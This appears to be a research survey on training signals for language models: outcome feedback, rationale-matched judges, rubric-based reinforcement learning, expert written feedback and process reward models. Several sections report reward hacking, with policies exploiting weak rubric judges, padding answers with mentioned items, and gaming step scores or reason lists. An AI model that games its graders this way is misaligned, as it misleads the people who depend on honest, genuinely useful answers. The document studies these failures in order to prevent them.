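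The tournament was a good setting for outcome accountability because every question had a clear answer within months and each forecaster could answer many questions. Chang and colleagues also acknowledge that critics could blame the particular guidelines they used. Some explanations for the earlier findings, such as anxiety about being judged, don't obviously apply to a model in training. The result about sharing knowledge may carry over more easily, since a score for accuracy doesn't reward a model for explaining its advice in a way that people can learn from.

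### When experts ignore what they know

An expert who wants to look competent may give the answer people expect from a competent expert. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) shows how this depends on what the person judging the expert can see.

In a medical version of Prat's example, half of a set of difficult scans show a tumour. Half of the doctors are able, but nobody, including the doctors, knows which. An able doctor always recognises a tumour but is right only half the time when there is none. A less able doctor is right half the time on any scan. Each doctor wants the hospital to think they are able.

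| What the hospital sees | What the doctor does | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Only whether the diagnosis was correct | Follows the scan | 62.5% |
| The diagnosis and whether it was correct | Ignores the scan | 50% |
| Only the diagnosis | Ignores the scan | 50% |

If doctors reported what their scans showed, a doctor who reported a tumour would have a 60% chance of being competent, and one who reported no tumour would have a 33% chance. Reporting a tumour therefore makes a doctor look more competent, so a doctor who sees a clear scan is tempted to report one anyway. If every doctor does this, the diagnosis gives no information about the patient or the doctor.

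Doctors can be discouraged from ignoring the scan if the hospital sees the results. If able doctors also recognised 80% of clear scans, and the hospital saw both the diagnosis and the result, wrongly diagnosing a tumour would damage a doctor's reputation enough to make doctors follow the scan. They would still ignore it if the hospital saw only the diagnosis. Prat gives the example of a health system reform, whose provisions are visible immediately but whose effects take years to develop.

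Ordinary RLHF resembles the bottom row, because the rater sees the recommendation but not its result. If raters expect a competent adviser to say that ibuprofen is fine, the policy gets the most reward by saying so, whatever is on the medication list. The comparison is loose, since Prat's expert is protecting a reputation, while a policy is rewarded for each answer separately. But in both cases, someone who can't see the result has to judge competence from how the answer looks. One remedy, based on the top row, is to have someone score the result without seeing the advice.

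### Research judgement scored by results

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) takes roughly this approach to measure how well people and models choose AI research experiments and interpret the results. Each of the eight tasks is an open-ended problem in an area such as choosing training data or making models resist hostile prompts. The person or model being tested proposes experiments, and a separate AI model writes and runs the code, so that programming skill matters less. The score depends on how well the final product performs on hidden data, not on whether the experiments looked sensible.

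The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), reaching comparable scores with less than half the computing time.

Scoring by experts' preferences gives a different impression. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The two tests used different models and problems, so their results could differ for many reasons. A model that disagrees with experts about a proposal might have worse or better judgement than they do, and agreement scores can't show which.

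TasteVal's tasks suit this kind of scoring unusually well, because it typically takes under ten minutes and involves little luck. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scores and the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54 times. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts, unlike the model in this test, had also been able to see their scores.

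Even quick results can mislead, because scores vary between repeated runs. The strongest experts measured this variation first, then ignored any single improvement smaller than it. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run, so it was more likely to treat a chance improvement as a real one. Good results also didn't require original ideas. The researchers found no component that was new to the literature in any of the models' 540 submissions or in the experts' submissions.

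### Where results are quick and plentiful

Feedback based on results works best when the results arrive soon, similar cases recur and other causes are easy to rule out, but few kinds of advice meet all three conditions.

| Advice | When the result arrives | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Which small AI experiment to run | Minutes to hours | A single good score may be luck |
| Which product to buy | Days | The buyer may never learn about a better option |
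| How likely a political event is | Weeks to months | One forecast says little, so each forecaster needs many questions |
| Which painkiller to take | Hours for relief, longer for some harms | Serious harm is rare |
| How to reform a health system | Years | There are few comparable cases and many other causes |

A designer should check whether people followed the advice before treating the outcome as feedback on it. If a chatbot recommends ibuprofen and someone takes paracetamol instead, their outcome provides no evidence about ibuprofen. Randomly choosing between two acceptable answers makes the results easier to compare, but it would be wrong to include an answer that experts already consider dangerous.

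For the headache question, suppose one asker in ten takes a blood thinner, and one in a thousand of those bleeds because of a dose of ibuprofen. A developer would have to follow up about 10,000 people to expect one such bleed, and might mistake it for a bleed that would have happened anyway. Pharmacists already advise against combining the two drugs, based on experience with far more patients, so a few labels from pharmacists who can see the medication list would probably teach the model more than the follow-up would.

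## Asking raters for reasons, rubrics and corrections

A preference label leaves out the rater's reasons, so a pharmacist's label on the headache question is more useful if the pharmacist also explains it. The three main things raters can add to a preference are reasons, rubrics and corrections.

| What the rater gives | What it adds | Main cost | How it enters training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reason | The difference between the answers that decided the choice | A little more time per comparison | A model judge earns reward for matching the reasons as well as the verdict |
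| A rubric | A standard for grading any new answer | Experts have to write criteria for each prompt or type of task | A model judge checks each criterion, and the points become the reward |
| A written correction | What is wrong with one answer and how to improve it | The most time per answer | A model judge learns to write similar feedback, and its scores become the reward |

### Matching a judge's reasons to people's reasons

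Many model judges write out their reasons before giving a verdict, so a developer can compare those reasons with a person's. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), most of them from Alibaba's Qwen team, did this in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* with HelpSteer3, a public dataset of preferences that expert raters had explained in their own words. They had GPT-5 split the explanations for 1,000 comparisons into separate points and drop duplicates and vague remarks, which left about four points per comparison.

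Each model under test then listed a fixed number of reasons and chose an answer. Another model matched these reasons to the human points. Each reason could match only one point, so a single broad complaint couldn't cover several. The measure, called rationale consistency, is the average share of the human points matched by the tested model's reasons.

In one comparison, a user wanted advertisements for Tips, with a limit of 100 and a message about playing in advance. The human raters preferred answer B, noting that A left out the name, used hashtags and ran over 100 characters, and that B didn't mention playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini also chose B. o3's explanation included three of the raters' four points, while o3-mini's included none and listed B's emoji and its "Under 100 Characters" label as strengths.

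Over the whole test, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best models scored only about 0.4 on consistency, which isn't necessarily bad, because two people judging the same pair would also list partly different reasons. The gap in consistency between judges with similar accuracy is more informative than the scores themselves.

Wang and colleagues then trained judges with a reward that combines both measures:

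reward = match with the human reasons × verdict (1 if right, 0 if wrong)

The first term is higher when the matching reasons come early in the judge's list. Suppose a person gave four points, and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them. One out of one reason has matched at the first match, and two out of three at the second, so the term is (1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. If the matches came fourth and fifth, it would be (1/4 + 2/5) / 4 = 0.16. Extra reasons after the last match don't lower the term, so a judge can raise it by adding more guesses. The researchers limited the length of the list in their tests but not in training.

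| Judge | Reward used in training | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Reasons × verdict | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Reasons × verdict | **87.1%** | **82.0%** |

RM-Bench tests whether a judge detects subtle errors and whether attractive style biases its verdicts, and JudgeBench uses hard questions about knowledge and reasoning. The larger judges also served as reward models for RLHF. The policy trained with the combined judge scored 69% on creative writing, compared with 62% for the one trained with the verdict-only judge. On other difficult prompts they scored 21% and 19%, a difference that could be due to chance.

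Training on verdicts alone made the judge's reasons worse. Rationale consistency fell from 25% to 21%, and the share of reasons in which the judge praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. The combined reward raised consistency to 37% and cut that share to almost zero. Training on reasons alone also failed, because the judge began giving verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

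This method needs care when the rater has context that the judge lacks. A pharmacist who can see the medication list might write "this person takes warfarin". If the judge gets the question without the list, it can match that reason only by guessing, so the reward would train it to invent prescriptions. The developer should either give the judge the list or leave such reasons out of training.

### Right verdicts reached for the wrong reasons

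*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures spurious correctness, the share of a judge's correct verdicts whose explanation misses the decisive difference between the answers. In the paper's example, someone says they froze during a presentation. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but only because it uses bullet points.

Lai and colleagues compared two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three test sets. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts rested on the wrong reasons, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. The same small policy improved when trained on rewards from Qwen3-14B and got worse when trained on rewards from RRM-32B.

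Across seven judges, accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of only 0.37 with the quality of the resulting policies, while the share of verdicts that were right for the right reason had a correlation of 0.95. Much of this contrast comes from one judge, RRM-32B. Without it, the correlations recalculated from the published scores are 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter measure. The stricter measure still predicts better on all three test sets, but six judges built from two related models are not enough to establish how much better.

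Lai and colleagues also trained judges to give both the right verdict and the right reason. Policies trained with these judges averaged about 2 points higher on eight benchmarks than policies trained with judges that had learned only to give the right verdict.

The reference reasons are a weakness. On two of the three test sets, nobody had recorded why people preferred an answer, so the researchers told Gemini 3 Pro which answer had won and asked it to explain why. Its explanations may be unrelated to the raters' actual reasons. Gemini 3 Pro also decided whether each judge's reasons matched the references. As a judge, it had by far the lowest rate of spurious correctness, which may partly reflect agreement with its own explanations. The researchers checked its matching against human annotators and found good agreement, but on only 53 examples.

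People may make up their reasons afterwards too, as the choice-blindness experiment suggests. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) recorded what raters read before they chose. The 300 participants saw blurred text and moved the mouse over it to reveal the words. They chose an answer, then picked a reason from a short list. They reread the answer they eventually chose in 38% of trials and the rejected one in 25%. Most of those who reread anything looked at their chosen answer last. This fits the idea that people often decide first and then check, although they may also have reread the stronger answer because they were still undecided.

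Raters also tended to skip the ends of answers, where the weight-loss advice had its warning about disordered eating. A developer who records which text each rater uncovers can set aside any reason that refers to text the rater never uncovered. This catches careless explanations but not sincere ones that are wrong.

### How HealthBench turns criteria into a score

With a rubric, experts decide what matters before they see the answer. A prominent example is HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares it with a newer Chinese benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A model, GPT-4.1, marks each criterion as met or not met, and the score for an answer is

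score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points available

Here is an invented rubric of this kind for the headache question:

| Criterion | Points available | Long answer recommending ibuprofen | Short reply asking about other medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what other medicines the person takes | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| States a safe dose | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Says to take the medicine with food | 2 | 2 | 0 |
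| Suggests water and rest | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Lists symptoms that need a doctor | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| **Score** | 16 | **69%** | **31%** |

The long answer scores much higher even though it skips the most important question. If the rubric also deducted 10 points for recommending ibuprofen without checking for other medicines, the long answer would score 1 out of 16, or 6%. The result depends on whether the rubric's writers thought of that danger and how many points they gave it. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because its physicians set the weights without explaining why one criterion matters more than another.

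One of HealthBench's themes, context seeking, covers conversations in which the user has left out something important, and the rubrics can award points for asking about it. But physicians often disagree about whether an answer has asked. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed about 61,000 judgements on 34 criteria that HealthBench applies across many conversations. Usually two physicians had checked each criterion for a given answer, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people marking at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time, so agreement was only modestly better than chance. Context seeking had the highest rate of disagreement, at 30%.

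Physicians disagreed in 28% of cases where the user's message was ambiguous or lacked information, compared with 13% where nothing was uncertain and 13% where only the medicine itself was uncertain. This is another reason to give raters the facts of the case, although missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

### What happens when models train on rubrics

Training on rubrics can bring substantial gains. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports training two small Qwen models on rubrics for medicine, science, writing and dialogue. The smaller model's average over seven benchmarks rose from 39.2 to 45.6, and the larger one's from 44.0 to 50.4. On writing tasks, model judges given no rubric preferred the trained model almost every time.

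In medicine, however, the smaller model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on HealthBench's conversation-specific rubrics but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the shared physician criteria, which training hadn't used. These criteria test whether the answer gets the main decision right, such as clearly telling someone to seek emergency care. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury the referral in a long text.

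The cause was visible before training. The researchers edited answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. The reward therefore favors a policy that mentions more things and barely penalizes it for getting the main decision wrong.

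Shortening the trained model's answers by 42% didn't help. Grouping the criteria, so that an answer earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group, recovered about a third of the loss without rewording them. The researchers' full method also adds a "failure clause" to each group, which cancels the group's points if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. The full method raised the score on the physician criteria to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Having the judge read the whole list and give one overall score was simpler and recovered nearly 40% of the loss, about as much as the full method.

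Grouping can penalize a reply for something it does right. In the headache rubric, grouping the question about other medicines with the safe dose would cut the long answer's score to 50%. But it would also cut the short reply's score to zero, because that reply rightly gives no dose without more information.

The judge that checks the criteria can also make mistakes that a policy learns to exploit. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they had three leading models check the criteria that the policy's judge had newly marked as satisfied. In medicine, all three rejected 39% of these judgements by the weak judge early in training and 65% later. For the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

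Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, treated implied points as stated, or accepted text that was only roughly on the right topic. On the headache question, a judge like this might accept "check with your doctor if you have any health conditions" as asking about other medicines.

A better judge doesn't fix a rubric that leaves things out. Even with the stronger judge, models grading with the rubric preferred the trained policy, while models grading without it preferred the original. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to what the rubrics leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to adding up the points. Both explanations seem partly right, since grouping the same criteria helped but most of the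 loss remained, and the failure clauses add requirements that the original criteria had missed.

Researchers have proposed several remedies. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes repairing faulty criteria before training starts, and *MetaRubric* (2026) describes revising them during training in response to the policy's errors. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the policy trains on a random subset of the criteria at each step, which makes it harder to learn the exact checklist. Any developer could also copy that study's test, in which a stronger judge from a different model family grades the same answers as the training judge every 20 steps. A growing gap between their scores is a sign that the policy is learning to get high scores from the training judge in particular.

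### Written feedback from an expert

An expert who comments on a particular answer can point out faults that no rubric anticipated. The simplest way to use a corrected answer is to train the policy to imitate it, or to record it as preferred to the original. But an expert can read only a limited number of answers. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) instead use the feedback to train a model judge, which scores the rest.

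They tried this on two tasks with no checkable answer. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for the first experiment in an AI alignment research project. In place of a human expert, a stronger Claude model scored each answer and wrote detailed feedback on it.

The judge first learns from expert feedback on the untrained policy's answers. The policy then trains against the judge for a few hundred steps, the expert comments on a new sample of answers, and the judge learns from those comments before the policy's training continues. The new feedback matters because the policy's answers change during training, and so do the faults the judge has to recognise.

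The ceiling is the performance of a policy trained directly on the expert's score for every answer. The percentages below show how much of the gap between the untrained policy and that ceiling was recovered.

| Source of the reward | Qwen3-8B, stories | Haiku 4.5, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| The small model itself as judge, with the expert's grading instructions | 8% | 39% |
| The same judge with a rubric based on the expert's feedback | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
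| A judge fine-tuned on the expert's written feedback | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Another baseline used the feedback to improve the policy's instructions without training the policy. It closed none of the gap for stories and 25% of it for research plans.

The result for Haiku 4.5 is impressive, but the method would still take a lot of expert time. Training on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 samples, so 10 times fewer would be roughly 10,000 pieces of written feedback. At ten minutes each, that is about 1,700 hours, or a year's work for one specialist.

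The expert's written feedback seems to matter. When Ye and Benton trained a judge for the story task on the expert's scores alone, the policy began to over-optimise within 200 steps after every update. A judge trained on the written feedback without the scores did as well as one trained on both. The rubric's weaker results are harder to interpret. Putting complete examples of the expert's feedback in the judge's instructions usually didn't work well either, so the fine-tuned judges may have done better because they were trained on thousands of examples, not because of a fault specific to rubrics.

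Ye and Benton acknowledge that using a model as the expert simplifies the problem, and they ran each method only once or twice. The Claude model wrote its assessment before settling on a score, so the text probably contained much of what determined the score. A human expert, by contrast, may reach a verdict first and struggle to explain it.

### Knowledge that experts can't put into words

Experts often know more than they can say, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge. The testers who thought the GPT-4o update "felt" slightly off had noticed a real problem, but they couldn't have written a useful criterion for it. Lin and colleagues found that written criteria can even make a model judge match its expert less well.

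Training on reasons can make this worse. Wang and colleagues told GPT-5 to remove vague comments when it split up the explanations, so it would have dropped a remark that something felt off. Their reward also gives a judge nothing for a correct verdict unless the judge matches a stated reason. A judge that detected the same unexplained fault as the expert would get no reward for it, and training would push it towards faults that are easier to describe. A designer can avoid this by letting raters answer "I can't say why" and using those labels as ordinary preferences.

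Another approach is to help experts say more. For *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2026), a model used published research to draft lists of the criteria experts use in seven tasks, such as predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Ten specialists in medicine, astronomy and psychology then removed mistakes and added what was missing. Correcting a draft is quicker than starting from nothing, and the same list works for every new case of that task. But a list based on published research and group agreement is likely to miss a cue that one good clinician notices and has never had to explain.

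When several experts independently reject similar answers but can't say why, showing them those answers side by side may help them find the common fault, which can then go into the rubric. Their preferences are still evidence even if they don't find it.

Pharmacists can easily put the danger of taking ibuprofen with warfarin in a rubric, because they know it and can explain it. Their sense that a particular headache sounds unusual is much harder to write down, and may be recorded only as a plain preference for an answer of "see a doctor today".

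## Grading the model's reasoning

A model often writes out its reasoning before answering, and raters can grade that reasoning as well as the answer. The usual tool for doing this on a large scale is a process reward model, which scores each step instead of only the final answer. Researchers developed these models mainly for mathematics, where wrong steps can still lead to a right answer.

Suppose someone takes 2 tablets 3 times a day for 5 days, and a model has to work out how many tablets they need. The right working is 2 × 3 = 6 tablets a day, then 6 × 5 = 30 tablets. The model writes this instead:

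1. 2 + 3 = 5 tablets a day.
2. The course runs from day 0 to day 5, so it lasts 6 days.
3. 5 × 6 = 30 tablets.

The first two steps are wrong, but the errors cancel out. Answer feedback rewards the whole solution, so training makes both mistakes more likely. For someone who takes 2 tablets 4 times a day, the same mistakes give 6 × 6 = 36 tablets instead of 40.

### From labelled steps to a reward

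A developer first has to split the reasoning into steps, which is easiest if the model puts each one on a new line. Then somebody has to label them. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had raters mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral for doubtful cases such as a step that was technically valid but a poor idea. For most solutions, raters stopped at the first negative step, so the work took about as long as deciding whether the whole solution was right. In the tablet example, they would reject the first step and stop there.

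Labelling by hand is slow and expensive. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a cheaper method, in which the model finishes the solution several times from a given step. The step's label is the share of these continuations that reach the right answer. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) used 15 solutions per question and 8 continuations from each intermediate step. This requires no human labels, but if each solution has ten steps, the model must generate more than 1,000 continuations per question.

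These labels measure how often the model still reaches the right answer after a step, which isn't the same as whether the step is right. If the model corrects the mistaken 2 + 3 in six of eight continuations, the wrong step gets a label of 75%. A correct but unusual step gets a low label if the model rarely reaches the right answer from it. The method also requires a known right answer, which most requests for advice don't have.

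The process reward model learns from either kind of label to predict the chance that the latest step is right, given the problem and the steps so far. To compare whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiplied these chances together:

solution score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Multiplying the step scores makes sense when every step has to be right. Three steps with 95%, 90% and 20% chances of being right then score 0.17, although their average is 0.68. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, points out that a solution of 100 steps, each 99% likely to be right, has only a 37% chance of containing no error. A reward that adds up the step scores would therefore favour long solutions that are mostly correct but still wrong.

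*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes two main uses for the scores. A developer can generate many solutions and keep the highest-scoring one, or train the policy with a reward for each step. Training can correct the policy at the exact step where it went wrong, but it also gives the policy more opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors, a form of over-optimisation.

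### Two early experiments that seemed to disagree

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback. It used a model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. One version of the model learned only from final answers, by repeatedly generating 96 solutions to each problem and training on those that reached the right answer. Another learned to imitate complete solutions written by people.

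The researchers also trained reward models to choose among solutions. One kind learned from final answers and the other from 9,856 step labels, which raters produced by marking the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. Raters then checked the reasoning behind 200 correct answers from each system.

| Training of the policy | Method of choosing a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
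|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Scores from a reward model trained on answers | Reward model trained on answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |

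Training on final answers produced nearly as many correct answers, but more faulty reasoning. In one case, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still correctly concluded that someone uses 12 face masks in two days. The figures in the last column are rough. The 12.4%, for example, would be 2.1% if both raters had to agree that a step was wrong and 22.8% if one was enough.

In the last row of the table, training on a reward model's scores greatly improved the reasoning, which was surprising because the reward model had learned only from final answers. Uesato and colleagues found that its scores agreed with the step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the answer labels it had trained on. They suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the reward model than working out the answer. They also warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where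 wrong steps seldom lead to a right answer.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI reported a much clearer advantage for step labels. They used models based on GPT-4 and harder problems from mathematics competitions, and collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. To get more from each label, they mostly showed raters solutions that the current reward model rated highly despite a wrong answer. In a smaller test, labels on solutions selected in a similar way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on randomly chosen solutions.

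The process reward model's scores were used only to choose among the policy's solutions, not to train the policy. With up to 1,860 solutions per problem, the process reward model picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent mathematics and science exams, with 100 solutions each, it picked a correct one 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

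The two reward models in that comparison were trained on different solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed. They used the large process reward model in place of human raters. Step labels gave better results than final-answer labels at every size of training set. They also gave better results than the large model's labels for whole solutions, which could mark a solution wrong for faulty steps even if its final answer was right.

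Lightman and colleagues think the two studies are compatible. Their results suggest that a small number of step labels is about as useful as a large number of answer labels, and Uesato and colleagues had roughly one-eightieth as many step labels as Lightman and colleagues. The difficulty of the problems probably mattered too. When nearly every solution contains a mistake, learning where a solution went wrong is much more informative than learning only that it is wrong.

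### Why reasoning models learned mostly from final answers

Despite those results, developers trained the leading reasoning models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, mostly with automatic checks of final answers rather than step labels.

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, explain much of the appeal of checking answers with a program, which takes little compute, is accurate and needs no separate reward model. A process reward model has its own biases, and when the researchers trained a policy directly on its combined step scores, the scores rose while the number of correct answers stayed flat. Its scores were also much less accurate on harder problems, where help is most useful. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) likewise cites evidence that existing process reward models generalise poorly to problems harder than those in the standard collections.

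The usual training method compares several solutions to the same problem, so grading only their final answers teaches the model nothing if they are all wrong. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem and tries it eight times, there is a 66% chance (0.95⁸) that every attempt fails. Agrawal and colleagues found that a model with 7 billion parameters failed every attempt on 79% of the problems in one hard collection, and still on 78% after a full pass of training.

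Their solution is to use step scores only for problems on which every attempt fails. When some answers are right and others wrong, the reward depends only on whether the program marks the answer correct. They report average accuracy gains of about 20% for a small model and 12% for a larger one, along with less exploitation of the step scores. When the scores are positive, a model can still increase the reward just by writing a longer solution, because each step gets credit for the scores of all later steps.

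More surprisingly, training on final answers can produce a good grader of steps. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, asked a model judge to reason about a solution, label each step and then say whether the final answer was right. They rewarded it only for the last part, but its step labels improved too. The test below measures how well a judge finds the first wrong step, or recognises that there isn't one.

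| Judge | Labels used in training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | None | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 3,200 final answers | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Human step labels from Lightman and colleagues | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Sampled continuations | 28.9 |

The comparison with the older Qwen2.5 judges is not entirely fair, since they started from a different model and gave scores without reasoning first. But the improvement from 60.3 to 85.2 is large, and it supports what Uesato and colleagues noticed four years earlier, that checking the steps can help a judge tell right answers from wrong ones.

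Step rewards can still help weak models. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a model with only 0.5 billion parameters on school mathematics. Accuracy reached 63.7% when they rewarded steps that matched a reference solution, and 53.8% when they rewarded final answers. Their results don't support the abstract's claim that step rewards also lead to more valid reasoning. In a sample of 45 questions, the reasoning was valid for 22% after training on steps, compared with 40% after training on answers. The model trained on steps wrote longer solutions that more often contradicted themselves. A reward that gave 90% of the weight to steps and 10% to the answer led to valid reasoning most often, at 60%, and to an accuracy of 61.1%. With so few questions, some of these differences could be due to chance.

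### How much a final answer can teach about the steps

Theorists have tried to work out whether step feedback has a fundamental advantage or current training methods just make poor use of final answers. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, favour the second explanation. They start with a fixed collection of solutions, each with a total score that is the sum of unknown step scores. The learner looks for step scores that add up to the right totals. When the learner uses them to predict the value of a new policy, the error is at most roughly

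H^1.5 × √(C × log(number of possible reward functions) / number of solutions)

where H is the number of steps. C measures how well the collection covers what the new policy does. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes a particular step in a particular situation and how often the collection contains that step.

C depends on single steps, not whole solutions. Suppose a task has ten steps with two options each. The collection contains both options equally often, but the new policy always chooses the first. At each step, that option is twice as common under the new policy as in the collection, so C is 2. The whole solution is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as common, so a bound based on whole solutions would require far more data.

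This works only if different routes can lead to the same situation, as different moves can lead to the same chess position. For a language model, the situation is normally all the text so far, which only one route can produce, so C also rises to 1,024 and the advantage disappears. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this in their analysis of DPO, where each token counts as a step. They also assume that the true reward function is among the learner's candidates.

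They advise developers who use sampled continuations to reward each step for how much it raises the chance of success, rather than for the chance itself. A policy that maximises the increase also does best on the original task, while one that maximises the chance at each step may not.

Emadi reaches a more pessimistic conclusion from different assumptions. Two texts with the same content count as the same situation, and what happens next depends only on that content. Each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier step, leaving at most a fraction η of it, where η is less than 1. Everything after the step in question works the same way whether the step was good or bad. Telling the two cases apart from final answers then takes at least

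(1 − ε)² / (ηᵏ × Δ²)

solutions, where k is the number of steps that follow, Δ² measures how different the two cases are at first and ε is the permitted error. With Δ² = 0.1, a million solutions are enough to judge steps up to about 110 from the end if η is 0.9, but only about 32 if η is 0.7.

The two papers are consistent. Emadi explains that coverage in this setting gets exponentially worse as solutions grow longer, so the guarantee by Jia and colleagues isn't useful there.

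The pessimistic result also matters less to someone who cares only about the final answer. The evidence about an early step fades because the step has less and less effect on whether the answer is right. With η = 0.9, Emadi's bound implies that a good or bad step 110 steps from the end changes the chance of a right answer by less than 0.05 percentage points, at least for the policy that wrote the solutions. Many such steps could still add up to a larger effect, and an early mistake in a legal opinion that the client will read matters even if the conclusion is right. For such cases, Emadi recommends grading a few intermediate points, spaced evenly if the evidence fades at a constant rate and more closely where it fades faster.

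Learning from final results can be hard even when a problem has few steps. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study a model that gathers new data as it learns. They give an efficient way to learn from final results when a manageable set of situations covers everything the policy might do. But they also construct two-step problems where the number of attempts needed to learn from final results grows exponentially with the number of features the reward depends on, while learning from step feedback remains easy.

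All these theorems assume that the grades are right on average. If the person who graded the headache answer didn't know about the blood thinner, the final grade is wrong in a consistent direction, and no method of dividing it among the steps will correct that.

### Steps in medicine, law and advice

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, where a step is usually right or wrong whatever the reader thinks. A lawyer's view that a court would "probably" find a contract term unfair is harder to grade. It may depend on facts that emerge later, and two good lawyers may disagree.

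Good experts also approach the same question in different ways. One pharmacist might begin by asking what other medicines the person takes, and another by ruling out dangerous causes of the headache. Comparing each step with a reference solution, as Palandye and colleagues did, would penalise one pharmacist if the other had written the reference.

Multiplying the step scores can also be wrong for advice. A proof fails if one step fails, but advice often rests on several separate reasons. Suppose there are three independent reasons to avoid ibuprofen, each with a 70% chance of being sound and each enough by itself. Multiplying gives a score of 0.34, but the chance that at least one reason is sound is 1 − 0.3³, or 97%. A process reward model that multiplies would teach the policy to give only the reason most likely to be sound. Grading therefore has to account for whether the steps depend on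 one another.

The most serious problem in the headache example is that the model never considered other medicines. As with the finished answer, a rater could still mark every statement about ibuprofen as correct. Raters therefore need a way to mark missing steps as well as wrong ones.

There have been few trials outside mathematics, and most of them still rely on known right answers. The survey by Zheng and colleagues describes MedS³, a medical project that began with about 8,000 examples selected by people and added reasoning whose results could be checked with simple rules. This method suits exam questions better than open-ended advice. VersaPRM, also in the survey, covers several subjects, but models supplied most of its labels and people checked only a small share. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), developers supervised the reasoning of a system that answered questions about scientific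 papers. They broke the task into parts and corrected the ones that failed, but they too knew the right answers.

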